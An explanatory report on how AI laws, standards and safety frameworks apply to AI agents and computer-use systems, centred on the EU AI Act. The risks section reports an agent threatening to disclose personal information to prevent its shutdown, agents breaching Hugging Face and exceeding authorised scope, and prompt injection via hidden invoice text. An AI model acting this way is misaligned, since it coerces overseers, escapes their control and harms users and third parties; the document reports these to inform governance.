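# How AI laws, standards and safety frameworks cover agents and computer-use systems

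## What agents do, and which instruments might govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, with limited human involvement between steps. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do next. In late 2026, the large AI companies sell agents that browse websites, send email, edit files, run code and place orders. Most of the laws, standards, codes, guidelines and company policies meant to govern AI ("instruments") are older than these products, and their drafters mostly had in mind systems that classify, predict, recommend or write. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that much of this regulation assumes a human user always stands between an AI system and its effects on the world, and that agents break this assumption. If they are right, an instrument could formally apply to agents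 and still do little about the harm agents cause.

### A model, its tools and a loop

A language model on its own only takes in text (and usually images) and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

Suppose a firm of 20 people subscribes to a browser agent and lets it read the office email, fill in forms on suppliers' websites and pay invoices. An employee types an instruction to deal with last week's bills. The scaffolding passes this to the model, along with a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request that makes other software do something, in this case search the inbox for the word "invoice". The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces another call, perhaps to open an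 attachment, and the loop continues until the model produces a closing message or the scaffolding halts it to put a question to the employee. One instruction can set off dozens of calls, and the employee might not look at any of them.

Two features of this loop matter for regulation. First, the model has no direct access to the bank account, so what the agent can do depends on which tools and permissions somebody has connected. The same model may run both a harmless chatbot and the software that pays the bills, so, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the company that made the model cannot foresee every risk of the agents that others build on it. Second, emails, web pages and attachments enter the model as text, just as the employee's instruction does. Nothing in the basic design guarantees that the model will treat that material as information and only the employee's instruction as a command.

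Tools come in two broad types. Many agents work through programming interfaces, which are sets of commands that a software company publishes so other programs can use its service. These interfaces can have fine-grained permissions. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), its connector for Microsoft 365 could at first only search and read. Since 7 July 2026 it can also draft and send email, but only after a Microsoft administrator consents to the wider permissions and an administrator turns on the new tools for the organisation. It can still only read in Teams, Microsoft's chat program.

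A computer-use system operates a browser or desktop as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which the software takes a screenshot, the model works out the next step from this and earlier screenshots, and a virtual mouse or keyboard carries out that step. To help its first such model click in the right place, Anthropic trained it to count how many pixels the cursor had to move. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes the shift to computer use as making "the model fit the tools", where developers had previously built special tools to fit the model. Because the model receives a series of screenshots rather than a video, it can miss a notification that appears only briefly.

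A system that can click suits the small firm because its suppliers have order forms but no programming interfaces, and the system can use those forms without any changes on the suppliers' side. However, mouse and keyboard control has no "read only" setting. Some products can use both programming interfaces and mouse and keyboard control. When Anthropic extended computer use to subscribers' own desktops in March 2026, CIO Dive reported that the Claude model first looks for a connector to a service such as Gmail or Slack.

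### From a beta in 2024 to personal agents in 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the first public beta of computer use on 22 October 2024. The model performed poorly on OSWorld, a test of ordinary tasks on a full operating system, completing 14.9% of them, compared with 70 to 75% for people. While Anthropic was filming its demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and the footage was lost. In another session, it switched from a coding task to viewing photographs of Yellowstone.

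OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own browser. Its model scored 38.1% on the same test. Operator's reliability varied with the wording of the request. In OpenAI's own trials, it found a suitable London concert hall in eight of ten attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and a hint about the site's filters, and in three of ten when it did not. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, hand control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and decline banking transactions and decisions on job applications.

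These limits loosened as the products improved. By July 2025 OpenAI had folded Operator into ChatGPT. In November 2025 Anthropic opened its browser extension to all Max plan subscribers, with an option to approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out without asking permission again. Anthropic launched Cowork, its agent for office work, on 12 January 2026. Around the same time another agent, OpenClaw, became popular enough to set off a rush of competitors. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), several of these were marketed mainly as safer versions of OpenClaw.

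In autumn 2026, companies introduced agents that keep working when nobody is at the screen. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each Dot runs on its own cloud computer, with a browser and plugins for over 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Anthropic opened a preview of a rival, Claude Duet, on 21 October. By then, Dots and Meta's Muse were already popular with consumers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Two weeks later, Anthropic began letting American subscribers link their bank accounts to Claude to see balances and ask questions about their money.

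Agents have become more capable as they have gained more access. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots at their launch, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task. Few employees will watch an agent work for that long. OSWorld 2.0 is a later version of the test, so the score isn't directly comparable with those from 2024 and 2025.

### What can go wrong when software acts

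An agent's mistake can take effect at once, whereas a false sentence in a chatbot's reply does harm only if somebody believes or uses it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of timing: an agent may open files, retrieve credentials, run code or move money before any human reviewer steps in.

The most obvious risk is that an agent makes a mistake, especially one that nobody can undo. OpenAI's examples range from a typo in an email to the purchase of the wrong item to the permanent deletion of an important document. Telling an agent to be careful does not reliably prevent mistakes. Willison (2026) records a complaint from an OpenClaw user who told the agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete their inbox and could not stop it from a phone. Controls in the scaffolding seem more reliable than instructions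 alone. In tests of unintended outcomes, OpenAI found that extra confirmation steps and automated review of tool calls improved the results of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor.

Agents may also enter systems without permission. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, and that OpenAI then paused development. This is probably the most serious known case. The small firm faces a much milder version every week if one of its suppliers lets customers log in but forbids automated access.

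Attackers can also hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker. An invoice sent to the firm might include an instruction to pay a different account, hidden in white text on a white background. Anthropic warned of this attack when it released its first computer-use model, since any screenshot of a web page could contain such instructions.

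An agent can also go outside its task when no attacker is involved. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and the emails of a simulated company. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut the agent down, and the agent threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. It had interpreted the goal correctly but disregarded the limits on how to pursue it. Later models do better on tests of this kind. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of tests, compared with 48% for its predecessor without safeguards, though the July breach is a reason not to read too much into any single test.

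The last risk comes from agents interacting with each other. The firm's agent may soon exchange messages with a supplier's agent, and two systems that each work acceptably alone could together repeat an order, settle on a bad price or pass along an injected instruction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, already lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk that developers should consider.

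### The instruments and their dates

Statutes are legally binding and backed by penalties. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which reserves most of its requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk because of their intended use or their role in a regulated product. Statutes tend to state requirements in general terms. In Europe, harmonised standards supply the technical detail, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

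Voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, carry no penalties of their own. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, but it is not a harmonised standard. The EU's code of practice falls between the two groups because developers do not have to sign it, but adherence brings a presumption of conformity with the Act's rules for the most capable models.

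Leading AI developers have also published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI applied their frameworks to the first two computer-use systems. Anthropic concluded that computer use did not call for stricter safeguards than those already in place. OpenAI tested for autonomous replication and help with biological threats, and found no added risk over the underlying model. Those risks are sensible to test for, but they have little to do with mistakes such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

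Finally, since 2025 governments and standards bodies have begun to write guidance specifically for agents, Singapore's framework among them.

| Date | Instruments | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | |
| 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | |
| July 2024 | NIST Generative AI Profile | |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature | |
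| October 2024 | | Anthropic's computer-use beta |
| January 2025 | | OpenAI's Operator |
| From 2025 | First guidance written for agents | |
| January to March 2026 | | Cowork; OpenClaw and its rivals; Claude controls desktops |
| May 2026 | European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems | |
| June 2026 | EU postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties | |
| September and October 2026 | | Dots; Claude Duet |
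| December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk duties begin, by type of system | |

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) concludes from dates like these that the major regulations predate agents as a way of deploying AI, and that this leaves a structural gap in governance. The chronology is right, but a rule's age alone shows little about whether it covers agents. A recent rule can fail to cover a technology, while an older, broadly drafted one may cover technology its drafters never saw. Contract law, for example, is far older than software and still applies to orders that software places.

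### Four tests of coverage

It helps, then, to break the vague question of whether an instrument "covers" agents into four narrower ones.

1. Scope: does the instrument apply to the agent?
2. Duty: does it require something of someone?
3. Fit: does what it requires address the risk of action?
4. Enforcement: does anyone check?

An instrument fully covers an agent only if the answer to every question is yes. Discussions of AI law often stop after the first question, which is usually the easiest to answer.

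Article 15 of the AI Act would apply to an agent that a city's housing office uses to allocate a limited supply of housing assistance. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, which lists assessing eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use. The system's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market, must design it to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently. The provider must also declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

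Measuring accuracy requires a standard for right and wrong outputs, such as a set of labelled images for an image-recognition system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the housing agent has no such standard, because it must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. The provider could still declare a number, perhaps the rate at which the agent agreed with past officials, but that wouldn't measure whether the agent might overwrite a tenant's file along the way.

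Consistency is not much easier to measure. In Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran a vending machine, an improved version did much better in the company's own offices but then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Results from Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to the agent's performance at the newspaper.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act partly fits agents. Its accuracy requirement can apply to tasks that have a right answer, such as calculating an invoice total. Its robustness requirement, which covers errors arising from interaction with people and other systems, comes closer to the actual danger, though it is hard to meet. National market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, but they have nothing to enforce under Article 15 yet, because the high-risk duties do not begin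 until December 2027 at the earliest.

The 20-person firm will be a harder case for the tests than the housing office, because nobody designed its agent for one purpose. One company made the model, a second built the agent around it, and the firm subscribes. For some months the agent reads email, fills in forms and pays invoices. Then the firm advertises a job, the applications arrive in the same inbox, and the owner asks the agent, whose software hasn't changed, to draw up a shortlist. In January 2025, Operator would have declined to decide on a job application, but the firm's agent has no such limit and draws up the list.

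## Definitions and intended purpose: when the rules apply to an agent

The simplest reason to think that AI law misses agents is that AI laws hardly mention them. Written out, the argument is short:

1. The older instruments do not mention AI agents.
2. An instrument does not govern what it does not mention.
3. Therefore, the older instruments do not govern AI agents.

A law written before agents existed can apply to them without mentioning them. The older instruments contain fairly few references to agents, although more than in 2024. The view that they must therefore have a gap seems to rest on an assumption few people would state so bluntly, that an instrument doesn't cover agents unless it mentions them.

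### How silent the instruments are

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the draft harmonised standards do not use the term as a legal category either. They think legislators left the definition out of the Act deliberately. The Act defines AI systems by what they do rather than by how they are built, so that the definition would not need updating with every new design.

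The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026. The phrase appears in a new annex of codes for the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. A body that applies for official status must specify which types of AI it is competent to assess, and code AIH 0401 is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". The annex imposes no duty on anyone who makes an agent, but the code suggests that legislators believed an agent could be a high-risk system.

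The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* lists half a dozen passages in the code of practice for general-purpose AI models that deal with a model's autonomous capabilities or its use in agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers who follow the code must test what their models can do, including when connected to tools and scaffolding. These passages apply to developers of the most capable models, but not to a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. The code also carries less legal weight than many commentators have assumed. Gardhouse and colleagues say that following it brings a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the preamble to the July amendments states that such codes bring none.

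NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs influencing real or virtual environments. It describes these systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy and has no separate category for agents.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any type of AI that an organisation provides or uses. It takes its vocabulary from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which has defined "AI agent" since 2022 as, roughly, an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This older, textbook sense of the word is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. It also covers software that pays invoices, though it was probably not written with such software in mind.

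### What the definitions cover

Even complete silence would not matter much, any more than it does in contract law. What matters is whether agents meet the general definition.

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to. The small firm's browser agent seems to meet this definition because it works through a series of steps without approval for each one and infers what to do next from an email, an attachment and a screenshot.

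The Act's wording on "outputs" covers a bank payment made by an agent, even though the Act's examples are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The model's output is the tool call, and the payment is that output's influence on a virtual environment. The list of examples is also open, because it follows the words "such as". Nannini and colleagues argue that the clause about influencing environments captures exactly what separates agents from models that only produce text.

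The model inside the agent falls under a separate definition. Article 3(63) describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An agent therefore usually falls under two sets of rules, one for the company that made the model and one for the company that built the agent around it. Annex XIII, point (e), lists autonomy and tools among the criteria the Commission uses to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a status that brings extra duties to assess and reduce risk. Legislators adopted that wording months before Anthropic released its first computer-use model.

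The European Commission concludes in an answer on a help page that the two definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models therefore apply to agents too. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary. A court could disagree, but it is hard to see on what grounds. Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise how the Act deals with agents, also accept that most agents are AI systems.

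A law can therefore apply to agents without mentioning them, but companies then have to work out for themselves how its general terms apply to unfamiliar products. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or autonomous tool use. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which address agents in a few places. These guidelines matter because meeting the AI Act's definition of an AI system creates very few obligations by itself.

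### From scope to duty

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the risk tiers as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top and unregulated, minimal-risk systems at the bottom. An agent that is clearly an AI system can still fall into a low tier, where most of the requirements don't apply.

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The product route, in Article 6(1), applies to an AI system that is a safety component of a product under certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex I lists the laws, and medical devices are the most likely way in for an agent. The other route, in Article 6(2), applies to the uses in Annex III. These fall into eight areas:

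- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists specific uses within each of these areas, and the list is exhaustive, so working in one of the areas does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Commission can change the list only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

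Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. The provider assesses the classification before putting the system on the market, and the authorities may check that assessment. The classification does not depend on how many steps an agent takes on its own or how much money it can spend.

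The European Commission argues in its draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, so an agent sold for hiring is still a hiring system even if a manager approves every decision. Human oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems, under Article 14.

Article 6(3) contains exceptions for systems that have an Annex III use but little influence on the outcome. A provider can claim one if the system is intended only to do one of the following:

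- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate files
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a report
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendments shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. No exception applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work.

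Agents could have made these exceptions easy to exploit. A developer might divide a hiring agent into one module that extracts text from CVs, another that files them and a third that scores them, and then claim an exception for the first two. The draft guidelines would treat the modules as a single system, and would do the same for agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 75 includes that shared-purpose condition, but paragraph 90 could be read as denying the exceptions to any part of an agentic system, and its cross-reference points to an unrelated paragraph. Applying the condition in both places is the more plausible reading, since the draft also preserves the exceptions for procedural functions that are genuinely separable.

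A few rules apply outside the high-risk class. Article 5 bans certain practices for all AI systems. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and says developers may need to design safeguards to comply. A sales agent, for instance, could learn to press confused customers until they buy. The July amendments added bans concerning AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented. These took effect on 2 December 2026 and are not specific to agents.

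Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, and to mark synthetic content in a form that software can detect. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission issued guidelines on these transparency duties on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply. If the firm's agent emails a supplier's bookkeeper to query an invoice, Article 50 probably entitles the bookkeeper to know that the correspondent is a machine, but it does not prevent the agent from paying the invoice twice.

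Finally, Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI. The firm is a deployer, so this duty applies to it directly, but the duty is light. Since July, the article has explicitly not required anyone to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

### When the high-risk rules begin

The European Union's amending regulation moved the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start of the rules for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

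The postponement covers Article 6 itself, so strictly speaking, no agent is a high-risk system under the AI Act in December 2026. Companies that classify their products now are doing so before the article applies.

A system already on the market when the rules begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could launch a hiring agent in the autumn of 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. This may not help agent developers much, because they tend to replace the underlying AI model and add tools every few months. The amending regulation does not settle whether replacing that model counts as a significant change in design.

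### Nine kinds of agent

What an agent does helps show whether the high-risk rules will apply to it. Nannini and colleagues divide agents into nine categories. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes on outside systems and the people whose rights those actions affect. The technology matters much less, since most of these agents share the same basic design.

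| Category | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds, changes orders | Transparency duties; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews | High-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties |
| Finance and accounting | Reads invoices, routes them for approval, triggers payment | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
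| Sales and marketing | Qualifies leads, writes to prospects, runs advertising | Transparency duties |
| Research | Searches the web and internal files, writes summaries | Transparency duties; more if it feeds high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts and patches systems | High-risk if part of critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses, manages appointments | High-risk as a medical device |
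| Personal assistant | Drafts email, schedules meetings, books travel | Transparency duties |

Nannini and colleagues list only recruitment and healthcare as high-risk without a further condition, and the healthcare entry is too broad. They write later in the paper that a clinical agent falls under the product route if its intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device. An agent that only manages appointments presumably does not meet that definition.

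The table also leaves out much of the law that applies to these agents. Nearly all of them handle personal data, so the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) applies whatever their class under the AI Act, and some also fall under rules on cybersecurity or online platforms. For this reason, Nannini and colleagues advise developers to start with a full inventory of the agent's actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

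An agent is not high-risk under the Act just because it makes financial transactions, although an agent that decides who gets a loan is. Annex III covers private finance in two places, both under essential services. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies), and point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Annex III does not list making payments, and payment software is not a safety component of a regulated product. Published surveys disagree about agents that handle money, with one claiming that most agents fall outside the high-risk class and another claiming that agents making financial transactions are in it.

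The high-risk class exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm whose agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account has mainly suffered a commercial loss. Mistaking such an agent for a high-risk system is understandable, since moving money is one of the riskier things an agent can do.

The claim that most agents fall outside the class is true of the nine categories. It may also be true of the agents in use, but the categories cannot show that because they come from legal analysis, not a count. The claim also assumes that each agent has a definite purpose.

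### The invoice payer and the recruiter

The 20-person firm's agent falls into at least three of the nine categories, depending on the task. It is a personal assistant when it handles email, an accounting system when it pays bills, and a recruitment tool when it handles job applications.

Suppose first that the agent's vendor sells it only as an accounts assistant. Reading invoices, filling in suppliers' forms and paying bills are not Annex III uses, so the agent is not high-risk. The vendor still has transparency duties, and the firm still has a duty to support its staff's knowledge of AI. These duties would be the same even if the agent could spend the company's entire balance without approval.

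If a customer asks for 60 days to pay and the owner tells the agent to find out whether the customer is likely to pay, the agent appears to be assessing creditworthiness. An assessment of a company falls outside point 5(b), but the answer is less clear for a sole trader. The European Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons even when they act in business. Yet in one of its examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person when it uses only business data. That distinction may work for a scoring model with fixed inputs, but it is hard to apply to an agent that searches an inbox and the open web, where it may find details of the customer's divorce as well as the latest accounts.

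Suppose the vendor sells the same software as a recruitment assistant. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. An exception may apply, depending on what the agent does with the applications. If it only puts each one in the folder for the right vacancy, it probably performs a narrow procedural task, like the system in the draft's example that sorts school applications by grade level.

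A system that shortlists job candidates, by contrast, is high-risk even if the owner can disagree with the list and interview someone else. The draft excludes scoring and ranking from the procedural exception, and it does not accept a specific recommendation about a case as merely preparatory. Predicting how well somebody would do a job is also likely to be profiling, which rules out every exception. From December 2027, the system's provider will need risk management, logs and technical documentation, among other things. Until then, the firm has to rely mainly on older law, such as the GDPR's limits on decisions made solely by automated means.

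Rather oddly, the Act imposes almost no duties on the payment, which takes effect before anyone reads anything, while the shortlist is a document for a person to read, the sort of output the Act's drafters had in mind. The Act bases its classes on how much a decision matters to the people it concerns. That is sensible for a law on fundamental rights, but readers can tell little from the class about how much an agent can do on its own, or whether anyone can undo what it does.

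### An agent sold for any purpose

The firm's vendor actually sold it an agent for general office work, not an accounts assistant or a recruitment assistant. OpenAI's Dots are similar products. What is the intended purpose of such an agent?

If an agent's intended purpose includes only the uses its provider names, the provider can avoid the high-risk class by being vague. If it includes everything the agent can do, every capable agent is high-risk, even when a customer uses it only to book meeting rooms. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the law as unsettled on whether the provider's own description is enough, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent.

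In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes to treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies especially to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a use that the provider's advertising or examples promote. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials.

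On this approach, an agent is high-risk from the day of sale if its vendor advertises help with "all your office work" and excludes nothing, even if most customers only use it to pay invoices. It is also high-risk if the vendor's terms forbid using it for recruitment but a demonstration video shows it sorting CVs. An agent should be outside the high-risk class if its vendor rules out recruitment in all its materials and the agent declines to rank applicants, as Operator did in 2025.

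This reading of the Act seems fair when a provider advertises an agent for all office work. The definition of intended purpose includes promotional materials, and hiring is an ordinary part of office work, so the provider has offered the agent for hiring. The case is weaker when a provider has said very little. Paragraph 12 relies on what is foreseeable to decide what a provider intended, but the Act has a separate concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the draft itself describes as use outside the intended purpose. A provider could argue in court that failing to forbid a use isn't the same as intending it, and the argument might succeed.

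Nannini and colleagues see two options for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms. They can exclude fields such as employment, credit and healthcare, by technical means as well as by contract, or they can design for the strictest requirements of any foreseeable use. The second option looks very expensive. A provider would presumably have to show that one agent was suitable for hiring staff, scoring borrowers and marking exams, and could hardly declare a meaningful level of accuracy for all of them.

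Most vendors will therefore probably choose exclusions, and the amended Article 25(2) gives them another reason to. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that the system must not be changed in this way.

If this happens, few general-purpose agents will be formally classified as high-risk, but some customers will still use them to hire people. Much will depend on whether the software enforces the exclusion. Even a sincere attempt to enforce it would miss some cases. An agent that refuses to rank applicants may still list those with five years' experience and good references, and the firm's owner might not notice the difference.

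All of this rests on draft guidelines. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### State laws in the US

Several American states regulate automated decisions, and their laws depend less on how a vendor describes its product. Colorado passed the best-known one in 2024. Lawmakers later moved its start from February to June 2026 and kept debating a rewrite, so its design is a more reliable guide than its dates. The 2024 text treated a system as high-risk if, once deployed, it made or was a substantial factor in making a "consequential decision", including decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health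 care.

Under that wording, the firm's agent would have become high-risk when it drew up the shortlist, whatever the vendor had advertised. This makes a general-purpose agent easier to classify, because the class depends on the decision. The vendor's description still mattered for small firms, because the 2024 text excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties, including impact assessments, only if they kept to the uses the developer had disclosed.

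California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring. Their main duties for businesses begin in January 2027. The agent may fall outside these rules if the owner understands the shortlist, checks it against the applications and is free to change it, whereas the European Commission's draft would classify the agent as high-risk even then. The Californian rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or personal data, which a firm of 20 people might never reach.

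Illinois took a simpler approach. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited employers, including very small ones, from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment and hiring, and has required them to give notice when they use AI for such decisions. The law would apply to the shortlist whatever the vendor intended. None of these state laws would apply to the invoices, because paying a supplier is not a decision about anyone's job, home or credit.

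## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the firm's agent reads a €40,000 invoice from one supplier and sends the money to another with a similar name. The AI Act puts few duties on anyone for that payment, but somebody still has to bear the loss. The agent can't, because it has no legal personality and no money. That leaves the model's developer, the company that built the agent around the model, the firm, the employee who typed the instruction, and the two suppliers.

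Regulators decide who must take precautions and can fine companies that don't, while private law determines who can recover money from whom. A company can therefore owe compensation even if it meets all its regulatory duties, or break those duties without owing any.

### Duties along the chain

The AI Act assigns duties by role. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system and the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. In the small firm's case, three separate companies hold these roles. Employees are not deployers, because they use the agent under the firm's authority. Consumers who use an agent for private purposes are not deployers either.

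| Party | Main duties whatever the agent's class | Further duties if the agent is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is among the most capable | Agree in writing what information and access to give the agent's provider |
| Agent's provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic content | Manage risks, write technical documentation, build in logs and human oversight, assess conformity before sale, report serious incidents |
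| Firm using the agent | Support its staff's understanding of AI | Follow the instructions for use, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months |
| Maker of a separate tool | None | Agree in writing what information and access to give the agent's provider |

An agent sold only to pay invoices would not trigger the duties in the last column, even once they begin.

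Tool makers have the lightest duties, although tools largely determine what an agent can do. The company that makes the connector between an agent and a firm's accounting software, for instance, is neither a model provider nor a system provider. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this perhaps the hardest part of the problem. The Act relies on contracts to get information from these companies, and the AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for those contracts.

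A person harmed by an agent can complain to a national authority. But the Act gives no right to sue for compensation, so claimants have to rely on other law.

### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose matters most for agents, because a customer can do it without modifying the software.

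If a vendor advertised an agent for all office work and a firm's owner asks the agent to shortlist job applicants, the vendor remains the provider under the Commission's draft guidelines and the firm is only a deployer. If the vendor consistently excluded recruitment, the owner's single request arguably changes the agent's purpose and makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would then have to write technical documentation for a model it has never examined and assess the system's conformity before using it. A court might instead treat a single instruction as misuse that leaves the intended purpose unchanged. Article 25 does not specify how often or how deliberately a customer must depart from the stated purpose to become the provider.

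The vendor would also not have to give the firm documentation, disclose known failure modes or allow access for testing, because it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The exclusion that makes the firm a provider therefore also removes its right to the information it would need to act as one. That seems fair to a vendor whose customer ignored a plain warning, but it is harder on an owner who asks a question and gets an answer without ever having heard of Annex III.

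### What each party knows

Dividing duties works only if each party knows enough to carry out its share. Developers of general-purpose models usually have the most technical expertise, while agent providers and deployers know more about how people will use the product. This split in knowledge exists for all AI systems built on someone else's model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse, because some risks appear only when a particular model, set of tools and working environment are combined.

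The €40,000 payment shows how this could happen. The model developer might know that its model sometimes confuses similar names in long documents. The vendor knows that its software does not compare account numbers with those on earlier invoices. The firm knows that it has two suppliers with almost the same name. Any of them could have prevented the mistake if it had known what the other two knew.

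The Act's main remedy is disclosure. Model developers must inform the companies that build systems on their models, but this duty does not extend to deployers. A document written before release also cannot describe a setup that a customer assembles later. Gardhouse and colleagues want downstream companies to have the technical means to monitor and override agents. They also suggest that the AI Office, or another central body, pool the information companies already have to report.

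The knowledge that could prevent an accident is scattered, and the evidence about it afterward may be just as scattered. Srinivasan (2026) argues that policymakers should require infrastructure for tracing an agent's actions before harm occurs and courts have to improvise.

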